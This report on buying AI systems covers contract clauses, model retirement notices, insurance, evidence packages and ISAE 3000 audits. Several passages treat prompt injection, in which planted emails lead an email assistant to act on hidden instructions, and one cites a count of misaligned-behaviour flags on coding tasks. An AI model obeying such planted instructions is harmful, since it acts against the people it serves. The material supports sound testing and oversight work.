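The Digital Transformation Agency also offers a complete contract, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, for AI that runs on the seller's or another company's servers. It has one set of AI clauses for off-the-shelf products and another for custom systems or products that the seller also configures. The choice affects who is responsible for later changes. With an off-the-shelf product, the buyer is responsible for refining the system and monitoring those refinements. A buyer that adds its own instructions to an off-the-shelf chatbot would therefore have to test the result itself.

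The template's opening notes refer buyers to Australia's AI ethics principles, its policy on government use of AI and its AI technical standard, but do not mention the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Buyers therefore have to match that standard's guardrails to the template's clauses by subject, whereas Japan's checklist names its sources. The table below matches them for an off-the-shelf product and gives an example tender question for each guardrail.

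| Guardrail | Possible question to bidders | Clause in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (2) | What are the most serious risks in our use, and how do you reduce them? | Risk management (optional) |
| Test and monitor (4) | Which version did you test, on what inputs, and how often did it fail? | Training, testing and monitoring; detailed testing (optional) |
| Keep human control (5) | How can our staff stop the system, and how long does it take? | "Circuit breaker"; human oversight |
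| Share information along the supply chain (8) | Who built the underlying model, and what are its known limits? | Information about the underlying model |
| Keep records (9) | What does the system log? | Logging; document retention (optional) |

An agency can hold the winning bidder to its answers by writing them into the contract details as additional terms. The template also lets the parties incorporate other documents by reference, but it ranks those documents last if parts of the contract conflict, so a looser standard term could override a bidder's promise to test every update. As with the American clause, a seller cannot override the contract by making users click "I agree".

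In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body, replaced the voluntary standard with its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which condenses the ten guardrails into six practices that still include testing and monitoring. A contract that copied out a testing duty is unaffected, but one that only requires compliance with "the Voluntary AI Safety Standard" now refers to a superseded text, and is as ambiguous as one that cites the NIST framework without a version number. The law firm Maddocks reports that the government's AI Plan includes an intention to supplement the existing contract clauses.

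### Testing before deployment in the EU and Australia

Both governments' texts include testing before deployment, but they divide the work between standard and optional terms differently.

| Point | EU high-risk clauses | Australian cloud template |
|---|---|---|
| General testing duty | Standard | Standard |
| More detailed testing terms | Test in the buyer's environment on request | Optional |
| Acceptance test | Left to the main contract | Optional |
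| Delayed payment and termination | Left to the main contract | Standard |
| Audit | Standard | General audit right standard; audit of AI records optional |

Suppose the housing benefit system wrongly refuses 12 of the 500 eligible applicants in the sample. Under the EU clauses, if the city wrote the limit of four wrong refusals into Annex G, the supplier has breached that annex and must correct the system immediately. The main contract determines whether the city can withhold payment in the meantime. If the city left Annex G blank, it would have to argue that 12 wrong refusals are not an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

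An Australian agency with the same result is in a good position if it kept the optional acceptance test and set the limit of four in it. If it deleted that option, it can still rely on the seller's general duty to supply a product fit for the contract's stated purpose. "Assessing housing benefit applications" would be a weak statement of purpose, because the seller could reply that the system assessed all 500. The agency would do better to include the maximum error rate in the purpose. It could also make the rate a service level, which the seller must meet throughout the service.

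## Private vendor contracts: warranties, model changes and liability

A private company can demand the same safety criteria as a government can, but no procurement rule requires its staff to include them, and the vendor usually writes the first draft of the contract. The buyer's terms depend mostly on its bargaining power and on whether its lawyers ask for the criteria.

### How a criterion enters a private contract

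Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and its main worry is dangerous advice about medicines. If an employee signs up online and clicks "I agree", the hospital accepts the vendor's standard terms, which probably don't mention medicines.

For a larger order, the hospital can negotiate its own agreement. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) recommends a detailed statement of work listing the system's required inputs and expected outputs, so the buyer can monitor the supplier. Its sample wording favours the buyer, and it advises buyers who cannot negotiate to consider how much risk they can tolerate.

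The hospital can instead leave the main agreement alone and attach a security or safety annex, which it can reuse with other vendors. The annex would contain warranties, which are promises that certain statements about the product are true. Business Law Today (2024) recommends warranties on performance, accuracy and legal compliance, because they give the buyer a remedy if the system does not work as promised. The parties should also agree that the annex prevails if it conflicts with the main agreement.

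Buyers often send vendors a questionnaire before signing, with questions such as "Do you test every new model version?" A "yes" may not bind the vendor, because many contracts have an entire-agreement clause, under which the written contract replaces everything the parties told each other earlier. To make the answers binding, the buyer can attach them to the contract and have the vendor warrant that they are true. The buyer also needs a promise that the vendor will keep testing new versions, since a vendor that tested every version until January could answer truthfully and stop in February.

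Some of these requests are much easier to win than others. Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) lists audit rights, incident reporting and change management among the clauses that are becoming standard. It lists accuracy warranties and liability for false output as still contested.

### The Japanese economy ministry's checklist

Japan's economy ministry published a checklist for companies negotiating such contracts, *AIの利用・開発に関する契約チェックリスト* (2025). Its questions include these:

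| Subject | What the buyer asks |
|---|---|
| Inputs | May the vendor use our data for anything besides our service, such as training? When will it delete the data, and will it certify the deletion? |
| Outputs | Must the vendor deliver a finished result, and on what acceptance conditions? What does it warrant, and what happens if the warranty is false? |
| Security level | Does the system protect data as well as we need, and which documents show this? |
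| Audit rights | May we audit the vendor or request information? Can we require internal audits or certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security? |
| Logs | Does the vendor record what its own administrators and developers do, as well as what our users do? |

The ministry also suggests what a buyer can do if the vendor won't change a term. For example, a vendor may be free to use any information that falls outside the contract's definition of "input", so a buyer who has to accept a narrow definition should avoid sending unnecessary information.

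Vendors often keep their source code secret, so the ministry recommends indirect evidence of security, such as engineers' papers on the system's design, a list of its software components and a history of flaws found and fixed. A long history of fixed flaws can be reassuring, because every large program has flaws and a lack of reports may mean that nobody has looked for them.

Japanese law distinguishes a contract to complete a piece of work from a contract to perform a task with due care, which roughly matches the difference between result and effort obligations. The ministry considers the contract's label less important than the level of result the parties agree on. It accepts that a vendor may struggle to guarantee a model's performance. But it says it may be reasonable to hold a vendor responsible for a whole system it builds, because the vendor can design around the model's errors. This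 supports the hospital's case for a warranty on the whole chatbot.

The checklist mainly covers data. It leaves out warranties and indemnities for the service, liability limits and termination, although the ministry advises buyers to study those terms too. Those terms largely determine what the hospital can recover if the chatbot harms someone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

The chatbot's vendor probably rents its model from an AI lab on the lab's standard terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. The last row comes from the two companies' published model retirement policies.

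| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty on performance | None; services come "as is" | Services match their documentation in all material respects |
| Who judges whether output is suitable | Customer | Customer |
| Claims the provider covers for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers for the provider | Over its inputs or prohibited uses | Over its content, breaches of the agreement or any application it builds |
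| General limit on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months |
| Minimum notice before retiring a model | 60 days | Six months for most models, three for specialised ones, possibly two weeks for previews |

OpenAI has since replaced the 2025 agreement. The version dated January 1, 2026 still has the 12-month limit and still excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

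Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in these terms that a model will pass a safety test. Both publish safety evaluations, but a customer would have trouble enforcing them. Anthropic's entire-agreement clause lists the documents that make up the contract, including its usage policy and price list, but does not list system cards. OpenAI's customers are in a slightly stronger position because the warranty could cover a specific claim in the documentation, so a careful customer would save a dated copy of it.

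The retirement periods may be equally hard to enforce. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, but that page is also missing from the documents named in the contract, and the contract allows Anthropic to end the whole relationship on 30 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, three months later, and its list of retirements doesn't explain the shorter period. A developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

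OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers leave after some harmful changes, but gives them little time to decide. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days from OpenAI's notice. If an update materially weakens security, the five days run from the update, so they may pass before the customer notices the change. An update that makes the model discuss drug doses more readily may trigger neither right, because it expands what the service does and leaves data security unchanged.

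Providers have a reasonable case for these limits. They sell the same model for writing advertisements and for answering patients, often without knowing how a customer will use it, and a customer that pays $40,000 could cause millions of dollars in damage. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that vendors argue rigid warranties are hard to enforce when output is probabilistic. Even so, a provider could promise to leave a named version unchanged or to run its published tests before each release.

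### Counts from a study of AI contracts

TermScout, a contract-rating company, compared AI vendors' contracts with its larger collection of software contracts and, according to State of AI, published the results in March 2025 through a Stanford programme. Stanford Law School reports that vendors claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needed in 92% of the AI contracts, compared with a market average of 63%. State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* adds that only 33% of AI vendors covered customers against intellectual property claims and 17% warranted that they complied with regulations.

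A start-up's terms count as much as Google's in these percentages. State of AI also reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now cover claims over their models' output, subject to conditions, so many customers are better protected than the 33% suggests. None of the figures measures promises about safety. The closest is the figure for warranties of regulatory compliance, which five in six vendors did not give.

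### A safety warranty in a hospital's supply chain

Suppose the hospital pays a chatbot firm $300,000 a year, and the firm pays Anthropic $40,000 a year for the model. The firm warrants that no more than 1% of answers to a defined set of medication questions will be dangerous, and the chatbot passes the acceptance test. A year later the firm switches to a newer model without repeating the test. The rate of dangerous answers rises to 3%, a patient follows bad advice about a dose, and the hospital settles the patient's claim for $2 million.

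The hospital can show that the firm broke its warranty. But if the contract limits the firm's liability to one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $300,000 of the $2 million settlement. It might not recover even that if the contract excludes indirect losses and the firm persuades a court that the settlement counts as an indirect loss. The hospital should have asked for a clause expressly requiring the firm to cover patients' injury claims.

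The firm then turns to Anthropic, which gave it no matching safety warranty. Anthropic did not warrant that the model's answers were accurate, and it made the firm responsible for deciding whether they suited patients. It covers third-party claims only when they concern intellectual property. Even if the firm found some other breach, it could ordinarily recover no more than the $40,000 it had paid.

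If OpenAI were the supplier and the patient sued it, the 2025 agreement would require the firm to defend OpenAI and pay any damages, because the claim would relate to an application the firm built. The agreement's liability limit does not apply to this duty. The firm must also sign a healthcare addendum before it processes protected patient data, and the hospital should ask to see the signed copy.

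Some vendors pass the laboratory's disclaimers on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* found the same clause in three software agreements. The clause binds customers to the "most current version" of Anthropic's terms and has them acknowledge that output may be false. If the hospital's contract contains both such a clause and the firm's safety warranty, the firm can argue that the hospital agreed not to rely on the answers. The contract should state that the warranty prevails over the clause.

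Before signing, the hospital could ask to see the firm's contract with the laboratory. The Japanese ministry warns that the firm may be unable to disclose it, but considers it reasonable to request some disclosure when the firm needs the hospital's consent to use a subcontractor.

A higher limit for particular harms would also help. National Law Review describes "supercaps", which multiply the general limit for harms such as data breaches or injury to third parties. With a supercap of five times the annual fee, the firm would owe up to $1.5 million and the hospital's share would fall to $500,000. But a small firm may not have that much money.

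### Terms that narrow the gap

The hospital cannot make the laboratory give a safety warranty, but it can reduce the chance that a model change breaks the firm's.

**Pinned versions.** The contract can name the exact model version and forbid the firm to change it without the hospital's consent. A pin works only while the model remains available. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in the version's name. If other models last about as long, a three-year hospital contract will span two or three models. Requests to a retired model fail, so Make, a company whose software automates office tasks, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that their automations would stop working.

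Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate on their cloud services. Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades for some GPT-4o customers three weeks before retirement. The contract should name the cloud service as well as the model and require the firm to turn off automatic upgrades wherever it can.

The hospital needs to try the complete chatbot with the new model while the old model is still available. The federal clause has a similar term, but Zava points out that it is weaker when the contractor doesn't control when the old model is retired. The contractor then only has to pass on the laboratory's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to offer the new model once it becomes available. The hospital can follow Zava's advice and ask to see the laboratory's notice alongside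 the firm's proposed switch dates.

Sixty days' notice before a model shuts down is barely enough. If the firm takes a week to pass on the notice and another week to connect the new model, then gives the hospital three weeks to test it, 35 days have passed. If the test fails and corrections take 20 working days, the total reaches 63 days, and the old model has already shut down. It would be safer to start testing when the laboratory releases a likely successor. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was already on sale when Anthropic announced it as the replacement for Opus 4.5.

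The contract should require the firm to repeat the acceptance test on every new version and allow the hospital to run its own tests on the chatbot as patients use it. The hospital should keep its test questions and scoring rules outside the laboratory's tools, because the laboratory can discontinue those too. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on November 30, 2026.

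OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers to bypass its "protective measures or safety mitigations", but security testers do this when they try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. A hospital that runs such tests could therefore put the firm in breach, which would also remove the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses. The firm should get OpenAI's written permission before testing begins.

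If the replacement model fails its test, the hospital should be able to end the contract without a penalty, recover prepaid fees and take its data, logs and test results with it. The firm may resist because it could still owe the laboratory money. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum commitment generally falls due at once when a customer leaves without cause. A possible compromise is to let the firm try a second replacement, provided it passes the same test before the original model shuts down. The hospital also needs a fallback for any period without an approved model, such as sending medication questions to a pharmacist.

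### Insurance and AIUC-1

These terms still leave the hospital relying on a small firm's ability to pay. The hospital can require the firm to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance and prove its cover each year. The insurer then has its own reasons to ask how the firm tests its chatbot, and it can charge more for weak controls or refuse cover. Stanford Law School's article suggests insurance-backed protection to avoid the dispute over rigid warranties.

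Insurers have little claims history for AI, so they need another way to compare risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard for this purpose in 2025. It applies to AI agents and covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To be certified, a company must pass an independent audit of its controls and put its agent through adversarial tests. Insurers can use the results to set terms. The standard is voluntary, but the hospital could require certification in its contract, or an insurer could require it before offering cover.

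An insurance discount may give firms only a modest incentive to get certified. Suppose one firm in 200 faces a $2 million claim each year. The insurer would expect to pay $10,000 per firm annually and would have to charge somewhat more. If certified firms have half as many claims, certification saves the insurer about $5,000 per firm, which is probably less than a serious audit costs. Firms would then seek certification mainly to win customers such as the hospital. The discount would matter more for a company with larger potential losses.

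Insurance is also difficult to price because the losses may not be independent. Thousands of firms rent the same few models, and one bad update could cause claims against many of them in the same week. An insurer therefore cannot spread this risk across customers the way it spreads the risk of hospital fires across the country.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that include professional liability.

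In the hospital's example, the firm could hold two insurance policies and still have no cover for the accident the hospital fears most, because these exclusions can combine with older ones. If the firm's general liability policy has Verisk's broader exclusion, it won't cover claims over a patient harmed by the chatbot. The firm may also have professional liability insurance for faulty technology, but such policies often exclude bodily injury. The hospital should therefore ask for the policies themselves, including their exclusions, and require the insurer to confirm in writing that they cover injuries caused by the chatbot's answers.

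An insurer may also be able to cancel a firm's policy if the firm's application was false. A firm that told its insurer it tests every model update therefore has a strong reason to run those tests. If it skips one anyway, the hospital could lose the insurance money along with the warranty, so the hospital still needs to see the test results itself.

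## The documents buyers and auditors need

A buyer can learn little from a test result alone. If a firm selling a chatbot to a hospital reports that 99% of its answers were safe, the hospital still needs to know which version the firm tested, which questions it used, and whether patients now use a different version. The hospital can find out only if the firm kept records and the contract gives the hospital a right to see them.

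TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from a research programme on AI evaluation and documentation, treats such records as complete when a qualified reviewer who did not depend on the vendor's sales presentation can reconstruct the purchasing decision from them. A long file can fail this standard, since an agency may receive hundreds of pages of benchmark scores and principles and still not know which configuration produced the scores.

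### Eight documents and their contents

Suppose the vendor of the federal agency's assistant for sorting emails from the public claims that the assistant resists prompt injection. An outsider needs eight documents to check that claim.

| Document | Who produces it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | Buyer | The task, the users, the people affected, prohibited uses, and the decisions that stay with officials |
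| System card | Developer or vendor | The model and the software around it, intended uses, evaluations, known limits, and the card's date |
| Evaluation report | Tester | The set-up, inputs, scoring and results of each test, in enough detail to repeat it |
| Risk register | Buyer and vendor | Each risk, the measure against it, the person responsible, and the contract term that enforces the measure |
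| Change log | Vendor | Each change to the model, instructions, filters, tools or suppliers, its date, and the tests repeated afterwards |
| Incident record | Vendor and buyer | What happened, who was affected, the version in use, the cause, the correction, and when each side learned of it |
| Supplier attestations | Companies behind the vendor | Signed statements of what each company supplies, what it tested and which changes it will report |
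| Logs | The running system | Inputs, outputs, attempted actions and staff overrides, each with a time and a version |

The buyer has to write the first document because the vendor's claim depends on it. An email assistant that obeys a planted instruction does limited harm if it can only sort emails into folders, but much more if it can send replies. The risk register should lead to contract terms. If it lists prompt injection as a serious risk but the contract doesn't mention it, the agency has recorded the risk without requiring the vendor to address it.

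Logs let an auditor check the other documents. If the change log records a new model on May 1, the version numbers in the logs should change that day. If they changed in April, the agency has found an unreported update.

The change log has to cover more than new model names. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The product kept its name, but July test results on ordinary medical questions no longer described it. For a hospital the change was probably an improvement, since the chatbot would refuse fewer of these questions. Anthropic also has a different model, Opus 4.8, answer some requests sent to Fable 5. A record of the "exact version" therefore has to include the filters and any fallback model.

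### What makes an evaluation report repeatable

Another tester should be able to run the same test from the report without asking the first tester anything. For that, the report needs:

- the exact version of the model, its filters, its fallback models and the software connected to it
- the settings, such as how much computing effort the model may spend and how many attempts it gets
- the full system instructions
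- the dates of the test
- the test inputs, or the pool they came from and the method of drawing them
- the scoring rule and who applied it
- the raw results, meaning every answer and score, with failed and discarded runs included.

Even developers make mistakes about versions and settings. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Two days later, it corrected the model's name on figures in three sections and changed the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". The corrections were small, but a tester who had copied the original setting would have run a different test. A contract should cite a card by its date, because the developer can edit the text and will soon replace it. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 on September 1 and announced version 5.2 in *Introducing Claude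 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9.

The scoring rule needs the most thought, because the model can fail even when the system around it stops the attack. If the software blocks an email that an attacker tricked the assistant into sending, a report that records only "attack unsuccessful" omits the model's failure. The agency will need to know about that failure before it lets the assistant send emails without approval.

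A repeat test will rarely give the same number, because the output varies. If the first test found ten failures in 1,000 emails, a properly run repeat could easily find six or sixteen. An auditor who has only the totals cannot tell whether the difference comes from chance, a changed product or a lenient reviewer. The auditor also needs the raw results, to compare the two tests email by email and rescore the doubtful answers.

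### The documents that M-26-04 makes agencies request

The main federal documentation rules for language models are in M-26-04, the White House memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to request four things in every solicitation for a language model: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users, such as tutorials; and a way for users to send feedback about outputs that break the unbiased AI principles.

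Agencies may ask for more when the planned use calls for it. This can include system instructions, the types of output that filters block, red teaming, bias test methods and results, and any changes a vendor made to another company's model. An agency that requests only the minimum therefore gets whatever evaluation results the developer chose to put in its card. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend them.

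Agencies should label the documentation requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The law firm McCarter & English warns in *Flag On The Field* (2026) that a vendor that does not comply may also face claims under the False Claims Act. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it, but terms already in a contract do not expire with it.

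The Department of Energy's version, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), calls for considerably more. This May 8 letter to the department's contracting officers applies when AI is a predominant part of a purchase. Before the solicitation, the office that wants the system must write an impact assessment covering privacy, security, bias testing and human oversight. The solicitation should then state the intended use and its limits, set minimum accuracy and performance thresholds, and require a plan for bias testing and a procedure for announcing updates.

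The letter also contains a contract clause that applies to subcontractors at every tier. The vendor must keep its documentation current at no extra cost, give advance written notice of material changes, and recheck its compliance every year. On request, it must supply summaries of users' complaints, a description of its red teaming, and the methods and results of its evaluations.

The clause does not require the vendor to hand over test inputs or raw results, so the department may know how the vendor tested but be unable to repeat the test. The yearly check is also infrequent for products that change several times a year. The letter exempts the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories, until the department works out how to apply the rules to research.

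### The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

American cities and states have their own template, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which vendors fill in. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the city's privacy staff and colleagues elsewhere found that vendors were hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data. They formed the coalition in November 2023, and it had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025. The table compares the FactSheet with the federal rules.

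| Document | M-26-04 | Energy Department letter | FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Acceptable use policy | Use and limits in the solicitation; acceptable use policy | Purpose and intended domain |
| System card | Required | Capabilities, limits, known risks and data handling | Model type, training data, poor conditions |
| Evaluation report | Longer list only | Methods and outcomes on request | Test data, metrics, current performance, outside studies |
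| Risk register | Not listed | Department's own impact assessment | Questions on bias and likely errors |
| Change log | Updated disclosures suggested | Advance notice of material changes | How often models change and whether users can stay on the old one |
| Incident record | Feedback channel | Summaries of complaints on request | How to report problems |
| Supplier attestations | Vendor's changes to another company's model, longer list only | The same, on request | No separate question |
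| Logs | Not listed | Audit logs and logging features | Ways to monitor the system and review past actions |

The FactSheet requires more on testing than the federal minimum, because every vendor has to describe its test data and performance, but many vendors leave that out. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a metric without giving a number. On training data, 22 received the lowest of three scores. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and did not describe the test.

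Vendors did much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 received the top score. The difference is understandable because the coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry where future customers may see them, and several vendors treated the form as an advertisement. Others could not answer because they had built on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it.

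An incomplete form does not show that a product is unsafe, and Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed documents, not systems. They recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and adding independent audits, pilots or tests. A buyer can also make the form harder to evade by asking for specific figures. A vendor can answer "What is your current level of performance?" with an adjective, but has to give a number or leave a visible blank if the question is "How many test emails did version 3.2 handle wrongly, out of how many, and on what date?"

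### Checking one claim from a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, states that the model "performed similarly or better than Claude Opus 5" on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, a claim that matters to the agency with the email assistant.

From the card alone, the agency can confirm which model the claim covers, compare the summary with the detailed results, and see how narrow the claim is. The claim only compares Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5, so it could be true even if both models often obeyed planted instructions. It also leaves out any evaluations that Anthropic ran but did not report. Anthropic tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the figures may understate how well the complete product resists attacks.

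How much the word "similarly" tells the agency depends on the number of attempts, which belongs in the evaluation report. Suppose Opus 5 obeyed 2% of planted instructions and Opus 5.5 obeyed 4%. With 200 attempts on each, the newer model would still appear no worse in about 15% of tests. The agency also needs to know the scoring rule and whether the attackers could adapt after a failed attempt. Finally, it needs a configuration record from the vendor showing that the assistant runs on Opus 5.5 and listing its instructions, filters and permissions.

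The agency needs access to the finished assistant to establish how it handles the agency's own mail, because no document can show that. With access, the agency can send planted emails through the system and inspect the logs for attempted actions. Only someone with access to Anthropic's internal records could check whether the company left an unfavourable evaluation out of the card.

Buyers have almost no way to check some claims. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The sample is large, but outsiders have neither the tasks nor the system that raised the flags. A buyer should rely more on a smaller test that it can repeat.

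### An audit of Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) shows how much an auditor can learn from operating records, and what remains hidden without the vendor's documents. It audits Barcelona's employment agency, Barcelona Activa, whose analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

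Galdón-Clavell followed candidates through seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's decision. For each transition between stages where data was available, she divided one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. She treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. That threshold comes from American employment guidelines and has no legal force in Spain.

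Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs, while part-time and low-paid jobs showed no such gap. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

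The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. This is partly because overall shortlisting rates fell from about 18% to 9% in the same period, but the gap also shrank as a share of the overall rate, from roughly 36% to 14%. An audit of either year alone would have been misleading.

The auditors could not establish what caused the gaps. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of records had no gender listed. TalentClue did not give the auditors or the agency its matching rules, its signal weights, or any fairness tests it had run.

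The vendor was secretive, but Barcelona Activa also had not recorded which keywords its analysts searched for, which filters they used or why they rejected people. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and without those records nobody can tell whether they did. The agency could have kept these logs without the vendor's permission. For information the vendor controls, Galdón-Clavell recommends that public buyers require access to documentation, operating data and evaluation results before they deploy a system.

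Auditors' reports also need raw counts. The paper counts 242 candidates from outside the EU and reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers, which would be about a fifth of one person. At least one of those figures must be wrong or refer to a different group, and a reader with the underlying table could quickly resolve the discrepancy.

### Secrecy and ways around it

Vendors have three main reasons to withhold evidence. Their instructions and training methods may be trade secrets. A detailed account of a filter can help an attacker get past it. And publishing a test makes it unreliable for the next round. Logs and incident records are also hard to share because they may contain private emails or patients' questions.

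Public buyers face an extra complication because anyone may ask to see their files. "Everything's FOIAed", one vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues, referring to the Freedom of Information Act, and added that a competitor could end up with the answers. In an earlier version of the form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the GovAI Coalition warned vendors that it might publish their answers. Laws on public records usually protect trade secrets, but a small firm may not want to rely on an official's reading of an exemption to protect its main product.

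These reasons do not justify withholding as much as vendors often do. A failure rate reveals little about how a company built its product and does not show an attacker how to exploit it. Yet more than half of the FactSheets lacked results. Vendors may fear losing business if rivals quote a poor score, but that does not make the score a trade secret. M-26-04 sensibly advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, which few agencies could use.

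The easiest compromise is to publish a summary and keep the full version confidential. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (August 2026) with redactions and included a section on their scope. A summary used for a purchase should at least give the version, date, sample size, number of failures and what the test left out. A buyer still has to trust that the summary matches the full report.

Confidential review lets a buyer have a vendor's claim checked without holding the evidence itself. An independent assessor signs a secrecy agreement, reads the full evidence, perhaps on the vendor's premises, and tells the buyer whether it supports the claim. The contract should let the assessor report unfavourable findings and should list what the vendor may remove from the report. Otherwise the vendor could delete the findings the buyer paid for. The drawback for the public is that residents cannot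 request documents their city never held.

The third option is to have an outside party keep the sensitive material. For the email assistant, a testing laboratory could hold the planted emails, the vendor's system instructions and the raw results. On the day of the test, it would give the vendor and the agency a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. In a later dispute, a new auditor could open the files and check them against the fingerprints, so neither side could replace an embarrassing result undetected.

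Custody keeps the emails secret only until the laboratory runs the test on the vendor's servers. After that, the laboratory needs a controlled environment in which the vendor's staff cannot see the inputs. If the vendor won't provide one, the agency has to rely on fresh emails and a ban on training, as with the city's chatbot. Small cities could appoint one laboratory together to share the cost, which would also spare vendors from answering the same questions hundreds of times.

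## Audits against safety criteria

Few buyers have staff who can judge a vendor's test records, and a vendor with 200 customers would not want each of them to inspect it. Accountants solved a similar problem with the assurance engagement, in which one independent practitioner checks a statement for everyone who relies on it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the main international standard for subjects other than past financial results. Its examples include sustainability reports and compliance with laws, and a firm could use it for AI safety too. Practitioners need not be accountants, but they must follow rules on ethics and quality control as demanding as those for accountants. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022) contains an updated text, so a contract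 should cite the version it means.

### From the engagement letter to the report

Suppose the vendor of the federal agency's email assistant states that, in its own tests from January to June, the assistant acted on no more than 1% of planted instructions. The agency wants an audit firm to check this claim. The vendor is the "responsible party", the agency is the intended user, and the audit firm is the practitioner. Either the vendor or the agency may hire the firm.

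Before accepting the work, the firm must determine that it is independent and competent, that the criteria are suitable, and that it can expect to get the evidence it needs. If the vendor says in advance that it will withhold its logs, and the firm expects this to prevent it from reaching any conclusion, the firm must normally decline.

The parties then agree on terms in an engagement letter, which should identify the vendor's statement, the product version, the criteria, the test period, the level of assurance, the records and staff the firm may consult, and the people who will receive the report. The vendor cannot switch to a lower level of assurance halfway through just because the firm failed to find enough evidence for the higher one.

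Next, the firm works out where the statement could be wrong. The vendor might have tested an older version, left out bad runs or scored doubtful answers generously. The firm can compare version numbers in the logs with the test report, count the runs, rescore a sample and send some of the emails again. It also asks the vendor to declare in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. If the logs contradict what an engineer said in an interview, the firm must investigate until it can explain the difference.

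In the final report, the firm names the criteria and the level of assurance, summarises its work and gives a conclusion. It gives a clean conclusion if it accepts the statement, and a qualified conclusion if it accepts the statement except for a particular matter, such as one month of missing logs. It gives an adverse conclusion if it rejects the statement, and a disclaimer if it could not get enough evidence to decide.

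The firm's conclusion covers only whether the vendor's statement is accurate. The firm could also have given a clean conclusion if the vendor had accurately reported that its assistant obeyed 30% of planted instructions. A contract that makes payment depend on "a clean audit report" therefore also needs a maximum failure rate. Instead of having the firm check the vendor's figure, the parties can have it run the tests and report its own, which is a direct engagement under ISAE 3000.

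### Applying the five tests for criteria

Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The table applies these requirements to a question from the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide: whether an attacker could use prompt injection to cause unintended actions on the systems behind an AI product.

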